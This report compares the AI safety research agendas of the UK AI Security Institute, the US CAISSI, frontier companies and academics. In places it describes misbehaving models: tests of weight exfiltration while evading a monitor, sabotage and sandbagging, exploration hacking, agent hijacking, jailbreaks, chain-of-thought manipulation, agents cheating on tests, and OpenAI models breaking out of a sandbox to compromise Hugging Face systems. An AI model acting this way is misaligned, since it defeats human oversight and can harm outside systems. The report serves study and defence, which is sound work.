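# How government AI safety research priorities differ from those of AI companies and academics

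## Who sets AI safety research priorities, and what the research areas mean

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Harm can come from misuse, in which people use an AI system for attacks, crime or weapons. It can also come from the behaviour of the systems themselves, which in the worst case could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act harmfully and people cannot correct or stop them. Most of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

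Governments, AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations all do AI safety research, but they tend to focus on different areas. Government bodies put much of their effort into measuring what AI systems can do, setting standards and preventing misuse. Companies and academics put more into getting systems to behave as intended and finding out how they work inside. There are many exceptions, and the difference is smaller when one compares the work done under each label.

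### The institutions

The largest government team is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million a year from taxpayers. Ministers announced a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

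Its American counterpart is CAISSI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI and works through voluntary agreements with developers. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it closer to $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year by including part of a loan from another federal fund.

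Both belong to an international network whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, the EU's AI Office differs from the others, which mainly research and advise, because it also enforces a law, the AI Act. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute too. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) argued that the most important choices, such as the institute's mandate and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk, were still open.

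Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind exist to build and sell AI models. Their safety researchers work on how to train those models to behave and on whether new ones are fit for release, and investors and customers fund the work. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, points out that a small number of companies control much of the computing power, capital, expertise and access to the most advanced systems. They also control much of the evidence about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose. This is an overstatement, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests leading models before release. But AISI describes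 its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it depends on the companies' consent.

Grants fund most of the work of academic and non-profit researchers. Some of the money is public. The US National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research. Other grants come from philanthropic funders, which often publish the questions they want answered, as Schmidt Sciences does in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). Non-profits also supply infrastructure for other researchers, such as the workshops, competitions and fellowships in the Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* (the center has no connection with CAISSI). Much of what academic and non-profit researchers produce is a public good, meaning that many people can benefit from it at once and it is hard to withhold from those who did not pay.

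People and money often move between the groups. Between them, AISI's chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory for AI and biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that should help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks.

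### The research areas

A research agenda is a published statement of the questions an organisation intends to study or fund. Organisations choose their own headings, so comparing agendas requires a common set of categories, and seven are enough.

| Research area | Question that places a project there |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can a model do, what does it tend to do, or how well do its safeguards hold? |
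| Standards | How should everyone test, build or report, so that results are comparable? |
| Safeguards against misuse | How can developers make it harder for people to do harm with a model? |
| Alignment | How can developers make a system pursue what they and its users intend? |
| Interpretability | What is happening inside the model? |
| Scalable oversight | How can people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided? |
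| Effects on society | What happens to people and institutions as AI spreads? |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has projects in all seven areas, so its work can illustrate each of them. One of its evaluations compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment testing. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* includes plans for an uplift study in which people with little hacking skill attempt cyber tasks, some with an AI model and others with only the internet, and researchers compare how far each group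 gets.

Standards are agreed ways of testing, building or reporting on AI systems. They depend on measurement science, or metrology, the study of how to measure validly and with known uncertainty. For example, if a test takes an AI agent many hours, evaluators may be able to run it only a few times, which leaves the score uncertain. To address this, AISI researchers are exploring a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that pools results from related tasks and models so that evidence about one improves the estimate for another. A method like that becomes a standard when testers agree to use it, and part of CAISI's job is to help industry develop voluntary standards.

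Safeguards are technical measures, such as refusals and filters, that make misuse harder. Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers. AISI's specialists attacked early versions to test whether a user could get round them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. AISI's alignment team started with honesty because it reasoned that a deceptive system could hide its other flaws. The team is looking for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a model will have some property, such as honesty in a given domain, if its training has converged. Training has converged, roughly, when more of it would no longer change the model's behaviour. These proofs don't establish whether real training reaches that point. Researchers need experiments and more theory to find out, and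 training may fall short, for instance because a model never tries out the behaviour that training would have rewarded.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity, not only its outputs, to work out what the model is doing. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. AISI is investigating probes as a defence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do.

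Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving (later AISI's chief scientist) and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the argument instead of the task. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. AISI is working on a known flaw in this method. A dishonest debater can produce, in a reasonable amount of time, an argument so complicated that an honest opponent would need exponentially long to refute it.

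Research on societal effects covers how the spread of AI affects people and institutions. AISI runs large experiments on how chatbots change people's opinions. It has also begun to track how businesses and individuals use AI, to look for risks such as markets becoming unstable when many AI agents interact.

### Where sorting is hard

A test for deception can be classed as an evaluation, based on its method, or as alignment research, based on its subject. AISI plans to test whether models sandbag, sabotage research or try to preserve themselves. It lists these tests under "risks research", as work for its Autonomous Systems team, while its alignment team belongs to a different division, "solutions research". In November 2025, AISI's red team, which spends much of its time attacking models' defences, published the results of "alignment evaluations" of three of Anthropic's Claude models. A company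 could run much the same tests and count them as alignment work. Comparing headings therefore makes governments and companies look further apart than comparing subjects does, even when they do the same work.

AISI's research on human influence is similarly hard to classify. In one study, a player in an online game chats with another player, who may be a person or an AI and may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. This looks like research on effects on people, but AISI also regards the skills involved, reading people's intentions and manipulating them, as contributing to loss of control.

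AI control doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven areas. Researchers try to limit the damage a system can do even if alignment has failed, for example by having another model monitor it. The tools resemble safeguards, but the threat comes from the model rather than its user. Control fits best with alignment because both aim to prevent loss of control, and the AI Security Institute's grant programme already groups them together. *Our priority research areas* lets applicants work either on stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or on designing systems that do not attempt them.

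Finer categories are only a partial solution. For the *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate parts of a list of 105 research areas on importance and tractability. The list separates kinds of work that seven headings lump together, but it does not settle where to put a deception test. Most agendas are also too general to match to 105 areas without guessing.

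### What "priority" can mean

An organisation has priorities on paper, in its budget and in its publications, and these need not match.

Singapore's government convened researchers in May 2026 and issued Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), partly to encourage public and private investment in the research, but such a list does not commit anyone to fund it. An institute's own agenda is better evidence of what its staff will do, though it can leave out a lot. The AI Security Institute lists "dual-use science", the risk that people will misuse AI systems with strong scientific abilities, among its main concerns but withholds all details of the work. It also warns that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

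Spending and staffing are stronger evidence of priorities, but the public figures are often too coarse. AISI's £66 million figure doesn't show how much goes to cyber tests and how much to alignment theory. Comparisons also depend on what counts as AI safety spending. The package HM Treasury announced with an extra £120 million for AISI also included £165 million for AI and biosecurity, to detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures. British priorities appear to lean heavily towards misuse if that £165 million is counted as AI safety spending, but not if it is classed as public health.

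Publications are the easiest to count, but they depend on secrecy and permission as well as effort. In June 2026 the US senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the head of science policy, about reports of an order to CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). By November ABC News had reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The DualChem benchmark still came out in late October, but Scale published it, so a count of the centre's own reports would miss it.

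Some government work goes straight to ministers. AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Prime Minister read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the same session, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Publication counts can therefore understate the work of both governments and companies.

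### Three explanations for the division

Writers on the subject usually offer three explanations for why governments and companies work on different things. The first is comparative advantage, which means being able to do one kind of work while giving up less other work than someone else would. On this view, governments take on tests that draw on their security agencies' knowledge and leave the redesign of models to the people who build them. The second is limited state capacity, which implies that governments would do more alignment and interpretability research if they had the companies' staff, computing power and access to models. The third is political constraint, meaning that elected leaders and their officials decide what a government institute may study and publish, so its agenda follows their concerns. All three could be true at once, but they predict different things. If capacity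 is the main obstacle, an institute with more money should move into alignment, whereas under comparative advantage it should mostly run more tests.

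## What government agendas ask for

The British and American governments have both written down what their AI testing bodies should work on. Britain's AISI has a detailed technical agenda with lists of open problems, while the mandate for America's CAISI is six bullet points on a web page. The two documents differ in content as much as in length, and the British agenda includes much of the work that people usually associate with companies and universities.

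### How AISI chooses its topics

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its research agenda in May 2025. AISI looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and that governments have a role in addressing. The condition on government's role is much stricter for solutions, because AISI looks for ones that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver.

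*The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, gives a stricter version of the condition. It describes AISI's research as work that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing. AISI's own wording allows overlap with industry, since a government can be well placed to test models for hacking skills even though every large developer also does so.

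AISI names three routes by which its research should make a difference:

- It briefs decision-makers in the British government, allied governments and the security services.
- It turns findings into best practices, standards and protocols, and tries to get developers and other countries to adopt them.
- It tests companies' models as an independent partner, then tells the companies about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

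All of these depend on results that people outside the institute can act on fairly soon, which probably helps explain why so much of the agenda consists of tests.

### The six risk domains

Half of the domains are about misuse. For cyber misuse, AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to imagine damaging attacks, identify the skills a model would need to help with them, and build tests of those skills. By May 2025, AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests. These are quick to run but often don't show everything a model can do, so teams of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand and look for the least human help an AI agent needs to finish a task. AISI also does defensive cyber work, such as studying how to give defenders better access to AI capabilities than attackers get.

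Dual-use science is the domain that the AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps out of its agenda, but two October 2026 posts in its *Updates on AISI's work* describe projects in this area. In one, AISI tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but further training could undo it. In the other, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool achieves less.

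To test for criminal misuse, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to make a large set and ran it on a variety of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that this measures only whether a model complies with a single written request. A model could comply and still be useless to a criminal, so AISI also plans uplift studies in this area.

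The autonomous systems domain covers loss of control. Its researchers borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They also break a worrying ability into smaller ones and test each. They built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting a second model monitoring it.

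Much of this team's planned work is about models that might defeat the tests. A model could misbehave so rarely that a small sample of runs would miss it, wait to misbehave until a date when testing would be over, or recognise a test and deliberately underperform. AISI wants evaluations for each of these behaviours, and for whether models would resist the training that developers use to align them.

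AISI's work on societal resilience, which includes tracking AI use, was new in 2025. It uses interviews, field observation and statistics to study questions such as whether people are becoming too dependent on AI. AISI's research on human influence consists mostly of laboratory studies with volunteers, covering open manipulation, emotional attachment to chatbots, and steering too subtle for users to notice. In an AISI survey of over a thousand people, most British respondents thought AI should avoid expressing emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

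### Measurement and solutions

Two programmes serve all six domains. Science of Evaluations checks the quality of tests, including AISI's own, and tries to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tests it. Capabilities Post-Training tries to get a model to perform as well as possible by giving it better tools and instructions or training it further, because underestimating its abilities would make it look safer than it is. So a government safety team spends time making AI agents better at hacking. In May 2025, AISI's agent had the best known score on Cybench, a public benchmark of cyber tasks.

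In March 2025, the AI Security Institute argued in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that capabilities were quickly outpacing the means of making them safe. It said it would therefore go beyond measurement and both do and fund research on solutions. Under the May agenda, teams for safeguards, control and alignment do this work.

The safeguards team built AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives AI agents malicious tasks. The team found that leading models were surprisingly compliant even without jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round a model's refusals, and that jailbroken agents remained competent. The team also wants to know what makes a person good at breaking safeguards, and whether anything can protect open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away.

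The control team focuses on AI systems used inside the companies that build them, where they may have access to sensitive code. It worries that such a system might steal model weights or other secrets, run unauthorised copies of an AI inside the company, or sabotage safety research. AISI can't run these experiments on real company systems, so it built ControlArena, a set of imitation systems in which it tests whether monitoring catches the sabotage.

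It also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One sketch concerns a hypothetical AI agent that a company wants to use internally without it leaking data. The argument depends on three claims: attackers hired to test the system brought out its full ability to steal data, the protections work as well in use as in the test, and the developer cautiously estimated the chance of a leak from the test results. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails, even if the test scores were good.

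### Has AISI updated the agenda?

As of late October 2026, the newest research agenda on AISI's blog was the one from May 2025. The institute has since published work under the heading Model Transparency, which does not appear in that agenda. This work includes a May 2026 report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

The closest thing to an update is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026). AISI argued that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. It set out the practices and controls it considered most urgent as a contribution to industry standards, not as requirements.

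According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government also proposed four principles, or "guardrails", for an international agreement. One is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to a definition of alignment and oversight. Another is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. In the committee transcript that Byrne published, the Prime Minister added that these experts might work inside the companies.

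### The Alignment Team's plan

A day after the main agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Team published a fuller account of its own work. The team started from the view that no known technical method for preventing loss of control is reliable beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. AISI still held a similar view in November 2026, when it told the government that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

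The team takes an existing idea for aligning AI and sketches the safety case a developer relying on it would have to make. It looks for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. A specialist could work on that problem without having followed the whole argument, and AISI could pay them for the work. The team worries that alignment researchers otherwise choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, because it is hard to see which ones the rest of the field most needs solved.

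Its first worked example uses debate. A developer who trained a system this way would have to defend four claims, and each runs into known difficulties:

1. *Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.* A model might engage in "exploration hacking", which means avoiding certain behaviour during training so that training never gets the chance to reinforce it. The team hopes that interpretability or learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, will help.
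2. *Playing the game well leads to correct answers.* Dishonest debaters can win with arguments too complicated to refute. Human judges may also be reliably wrong about some questions, and a model could learn which ones.
3. *The system will behave similarly after release.* Real use differs from training. Continuing to train the system while people use it would help, but only on average.
4. *Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.* Whether this is true depends on who or what decides where the mistakes fall.

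The fourth claim shows why the team wants mathematicians. If the other problems were solved, learning theory would usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε were one in a thousand, a system that answered a million questions would get about a thousand wrong. Standard theory treats those errors as random, but an advanced model with harmful goals might be able to choose them, and would make them on the questions that mattered most. One response is to act only on some average of many answers. Another, which the team calls "unexploitable search", applies when a request has many acceptable answers, as a request for computer code does. The model would have to pick among them in a suitably random way, so that it could not choose a version with a hidden weakness.

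The team presents its asymptotic guarantees as a compromise between experiments and full proof. Experiments on current models may provide too little evidence about stronger ones, and a full mathematical proof that a real AI system is safe may be too hard. The team admits that safety cases based on such guarantees are far off.

Experiments to support the theory are difficult because researchers want to learn about future models but have only present ones. In "sandwiching", a person without expertise works with a model, and researchers test whether the pair can match an expert. But models may be unusually easy to align on tasks that people can check, so success could be misleading. The team also proposes having one group train bad aims into a model while another tries to remove them without knowing how the first group did it.

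One reader reasonably doubted, in a comment on the plan, that debate will work at all, but thought that several of the smaller problems would be worth solving anyway. The team agreed that it was important for some results not to depend on debate. It also conceded that honesty is not enough, since an honest AI researcher could still be wrong. Even so, the team thought that the problems already identified could occupy ten times as many theorists as were working on alignment.

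### CAISSI's mandate

Nothing in the American mandate resembles this. NIST gives CAISSI six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
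3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
4. Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.
5. Work with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services, on evaluation methods and on the evaluations themselves.
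6. Represent American interests abroad, by opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

The mandate uses the term "SI systems" for these, following a change of terminology that President Trump ordered in September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term does not refer to the superintelligence that AISI's Alignment Team worries about.

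NIST does not define "demonstrable risks", but the phrase most naturally means risks that a test can show in an existing model. Testers can ask a model to find a software flaw and see whether it does. They cannot so easily demonstrate that a future model would deceive its developers, which is the sort of risk that much of AISI's alignment work addresses. The mandate introduces its three examples with "such as", so the list is not complete, and CAISI could also test for loss of control if it had a clear enough demonstration. But the mandate includes no task under which CAISI would fund years of theoretical work on systems nobody has built.

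Two of the six tasks mainly concern foreign systems or competition with other countries, and a third concerns defending American interests in standards and regulation. AISI also works for its government's national security, but its agenda has no equivalent programme for tracking rival countries' models.

CAISSI's work has been somewhat broader than its mandate suggests. In December 2025, when the centre was still called CAISI, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed research on whether backdoors can be detected, on political bias in foreign models, and on how much AI raises people's productivity. CAISI had also built an imitation of Google's office software, containing thousands of invented files, to study "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) described an automated system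 that keeps improving its attacks and measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. In its tests, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than the American ones.

The same slides mention research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores. CAISI presented this as a measurement problem, since cheating makes scores unreliable. Alignment researchers would also consider it part of their field, because a cheating agent is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

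### What the AI Action Plan adds

Much of CAISI's work came from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. It gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including helping to develop the science of measuring AI, keeping national security tests up to date, and publishing evaluations of Chinese models. The item on Chinese models uses "alignment" to mean agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Other items covered security standards for AI data centres, a benchmark for tools that detect faked evidence, and guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations.

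The Action Plan also has a section on interpretability, control and robustness, which departs from the usual picture of a government that measures and leaves alignment to others. The White House argued that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on all three topics under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious technology projects, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted the government's next plan for AI research and development to prioritise them.

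CAISI's mandate therefore doesn't cover everything the US government wants from AI safety research. Comparing only CAISI with Anthropic or OpenAI would miss the request for interpretability, because the White House gave the lead to a different agency. NIST's slides quote many Action Plan items that CAISI and its sister laboratory were working on, and none of them mentions interpretability. However, a recommendation is weak evidence of a priority until an agency commits money and people to it. The White House's motive also differs from AISI's, because it presented unexplained behaviour mainly as an obstacle to using AI, while AISI's Alignment Team sees it as a possible route to losing control of AI.

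### Are Britain and the United States typical?

Governments' shared priorities are clearest in the work of their international network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 its members published a joint exercise in testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A year later, the AI Security Institute reported that the network had completed its first guidance on best practice. The ten governments have different politics, but they seem to find it easier to agree on how to test a model than on how to align one.

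The European Union's priorities overlap more with AISI's than with CAISI's. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, singles out four risks for developers of the most powerful models to assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code leaves most of the work to companies, so it shows which risks European officials care about but not what research they do.

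The Singapore Consensus is broader. Singapore's government convened researchers in 2025 to write the first version, which divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. It therefore covers alignment and oversight as well as testing. But many of the contributors came from universities and companies, so its breadth may reflect their priorities more than the government's.

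### The agendas side by side

In the table, "own item" means the topic has its own heading, team or task, or shares a heading with closely related topics. "Part" means it comes up within another item. Control counts as alignment.

| Research area | AISI research agenda | AISI Alignment Team | CAISSI mandate | US AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Own item | Part | Own item | Own item |
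| Standards | Part | Absent | Own item | Part |
| Safeguards against misuse | Own item | Absent | Part | Part |
| Alignment | Own item | Own item | Absent | Own item |
| Interpretability | Part | Part | Absent | Own item |
| Scalable oversight | Part | Own item | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on society | Own item | Absent | Part | Part |

Several of these entries are debatable. In the Action Plan, robustness means that a model withstands attempts to manipulate it. This helps stop criminals from misusing a model, but it also protects innocent users from attackers who hijack their agents, which is not strictly a safeguard against misuse. CAISI's "malign foreign influence" could be a security problem if the harm is a stolen file, or an effect on society if the harm is a changed opinion.

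Backdoors are the hardest case. A tester can search for one by trying many inputs or by examining the model's internal activity, which is interpretability research. NIST asks CAISI to look for backdoors in foreign models but doesn't specify a method, so the centre might do interpretability research even though its mandate doesn't mention it.

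## What companies and academics say they work on

The published plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI devote far more space to alignment than CAISI's mandate does. The companies also write a lot about evaluation and misuse, because each has a safety framework that sets the protections a model needs according to what it can do. Academics list many of the same problems but put more weight on explaining why methods work and on effects outside the lab.

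### The companies' 2025 agendas

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists problems that members of the company's alignment team wanted someone to solve. These include measuring models' capabilities and alignment, finding out what a model is "thinking", AI control, scalable oversight and resistance to attacks by users. Anthropic didn't have the capacity to work on many of these problems itself, so the list is better evidence of what its researchers thought was important than of what they were working on.

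Several of the problems concern mistakes in supervision. Like AISI's Alignment Team, Anthropic's researchers worried that a model could learn where its judges are reliably wrong. They compared this to a student who learns what a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan. It divides severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes (where the AI causes harm without realising it) and structural risks, which come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues thought that ordinary safety engineering would prevent most severe mistakes, and that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

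Google DeepMind found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so it favoured methods that engineers could quickly add to the way companies already train models. It would first try to train a model to pursue the intended goals. As a fallback, it would use AI control, which treats the model as an untrusted insider.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind put more emphasis than Anthropic on monitoring, security and training for unusual situations. OpenAI had focused on automating alignment research, which Google DeepMind saw as a way to speed up its work rather than as the main aim.

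### How the main methods work

In one common kind of alignment training, people or AI models grade a model's behaviour, often against written principles. Reinforcement learning then makes highly graded behaviour more common. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this training can be very effective in the average case but also brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers. Companies also have a commercial reason to like it, because training on human feedback made early AI assistants useful.

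Another approach relies on what a model has already learned from human writing. Developers add training documents that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards a well-behaved character. According to Pachocki, later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

Companies also work on scalable oversight, the problem of judging a model's behaviour as models become more capable, and they want AI to help with it. Google DeepMind's plan includes a form of debate. Researchers also study "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which they train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and see whether it outperforms the weaker model. Both ideas suit a company that expects its models to keep improving, because better models could be better supervisors, while human experts would remain scarce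 and expensive.

Companies can also examine a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind has built probes into its Gemini models to detect misuse. Anthropic's researchers hoped it would be harder for a model to disguise its internal activity than its words, but they worried that a probe trained on artificial examples would miss real ones.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI tries not to grade this text during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad plans there. Monitoring the chain of thought has been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations. Shah and Farquhar (2026) argued in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this might work because a model can often leave its real reasoning out when a task is easy, but needs the written steps to solve a hard one.

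By September 2026, however, Pachocki thought OpenAI could rely on this method less and less. Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. Their reasoning was also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise many of those messages.

### What the companies prioritised in 2026

Google DeepMind's main safety team began to work more on current Gemini models. It had previously avoided problems that mattered mainly for those models, because such problems took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. Shah and Farquhar explained that the team now expected lessons from current models to carry over to systems that could greatly speed up AI research. Near-future Gemini models might even do that research themselves, in which case aligning them would matter directly.

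The interpretability team also shifted its focus away from sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a model's internal activity into parts people can recognise, after getting mostly negative results with them on practical tasks. It switched to problems where it could measure whether interpretability helped. In one case, the team found that ambiguous instructions explained why a model appeared to be trying to preserve itself.

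Google DeepMind still does theoretical research. Like AISI, its researchers have worked on a flaw in debate that lets a dishonest debater hide a false step among many hard ones. In their version, the honest debater estimates the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, which it can't do because its own argument is so tangled.

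Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as revised in May 2026, has seven goals with target dates. Two concern security, two concern misuse, one is a set of policy proposals, and one is to record and monitor all of the company's critical AI development. The only alignment goal was to check Anthropic's training data systematically against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and to assess the models partly through interpretability, both by October 2026. The roadmap probably understates Anthropic's alignment research, because the company wrote it partly to make departments work together on large projects.

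Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is much more about misaligned models. Anthropic's researchers often plant a flaw in a model and test whether their tools can find it. In March 2026 they released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that others could do the same. Some of the research also aims to prevent misuse. In July they described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which a developer could switch off for most users.

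Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to accomplish the assigned task, from value alignment, which means acting on good principles even when goals conflict or nobody is watching. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run, but he doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how a model's values carry over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers testing whether alignment worked arguably more important than the alignment techniques themselves. This view is close to the government institutes' emphasis on measurement.

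OpenAI had recently seen alignment training fail. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki noted that the models had stayed within one limit, not manipulating people, but had violated the spirit of others.

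OpenAI's newer statements accordingly put more weight on containment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages of protection. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff start using them, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release.

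### Getting AI to do alignment research

OpenAI still wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on whether this could work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten problems in small open-weight models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

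Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and test it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's code, but they could not use benchmark data or train the model to imitate a stronger one.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model went from 60% to 70%, for example, the method closed a quarter of the 40-point gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

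For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and those methods also worked.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

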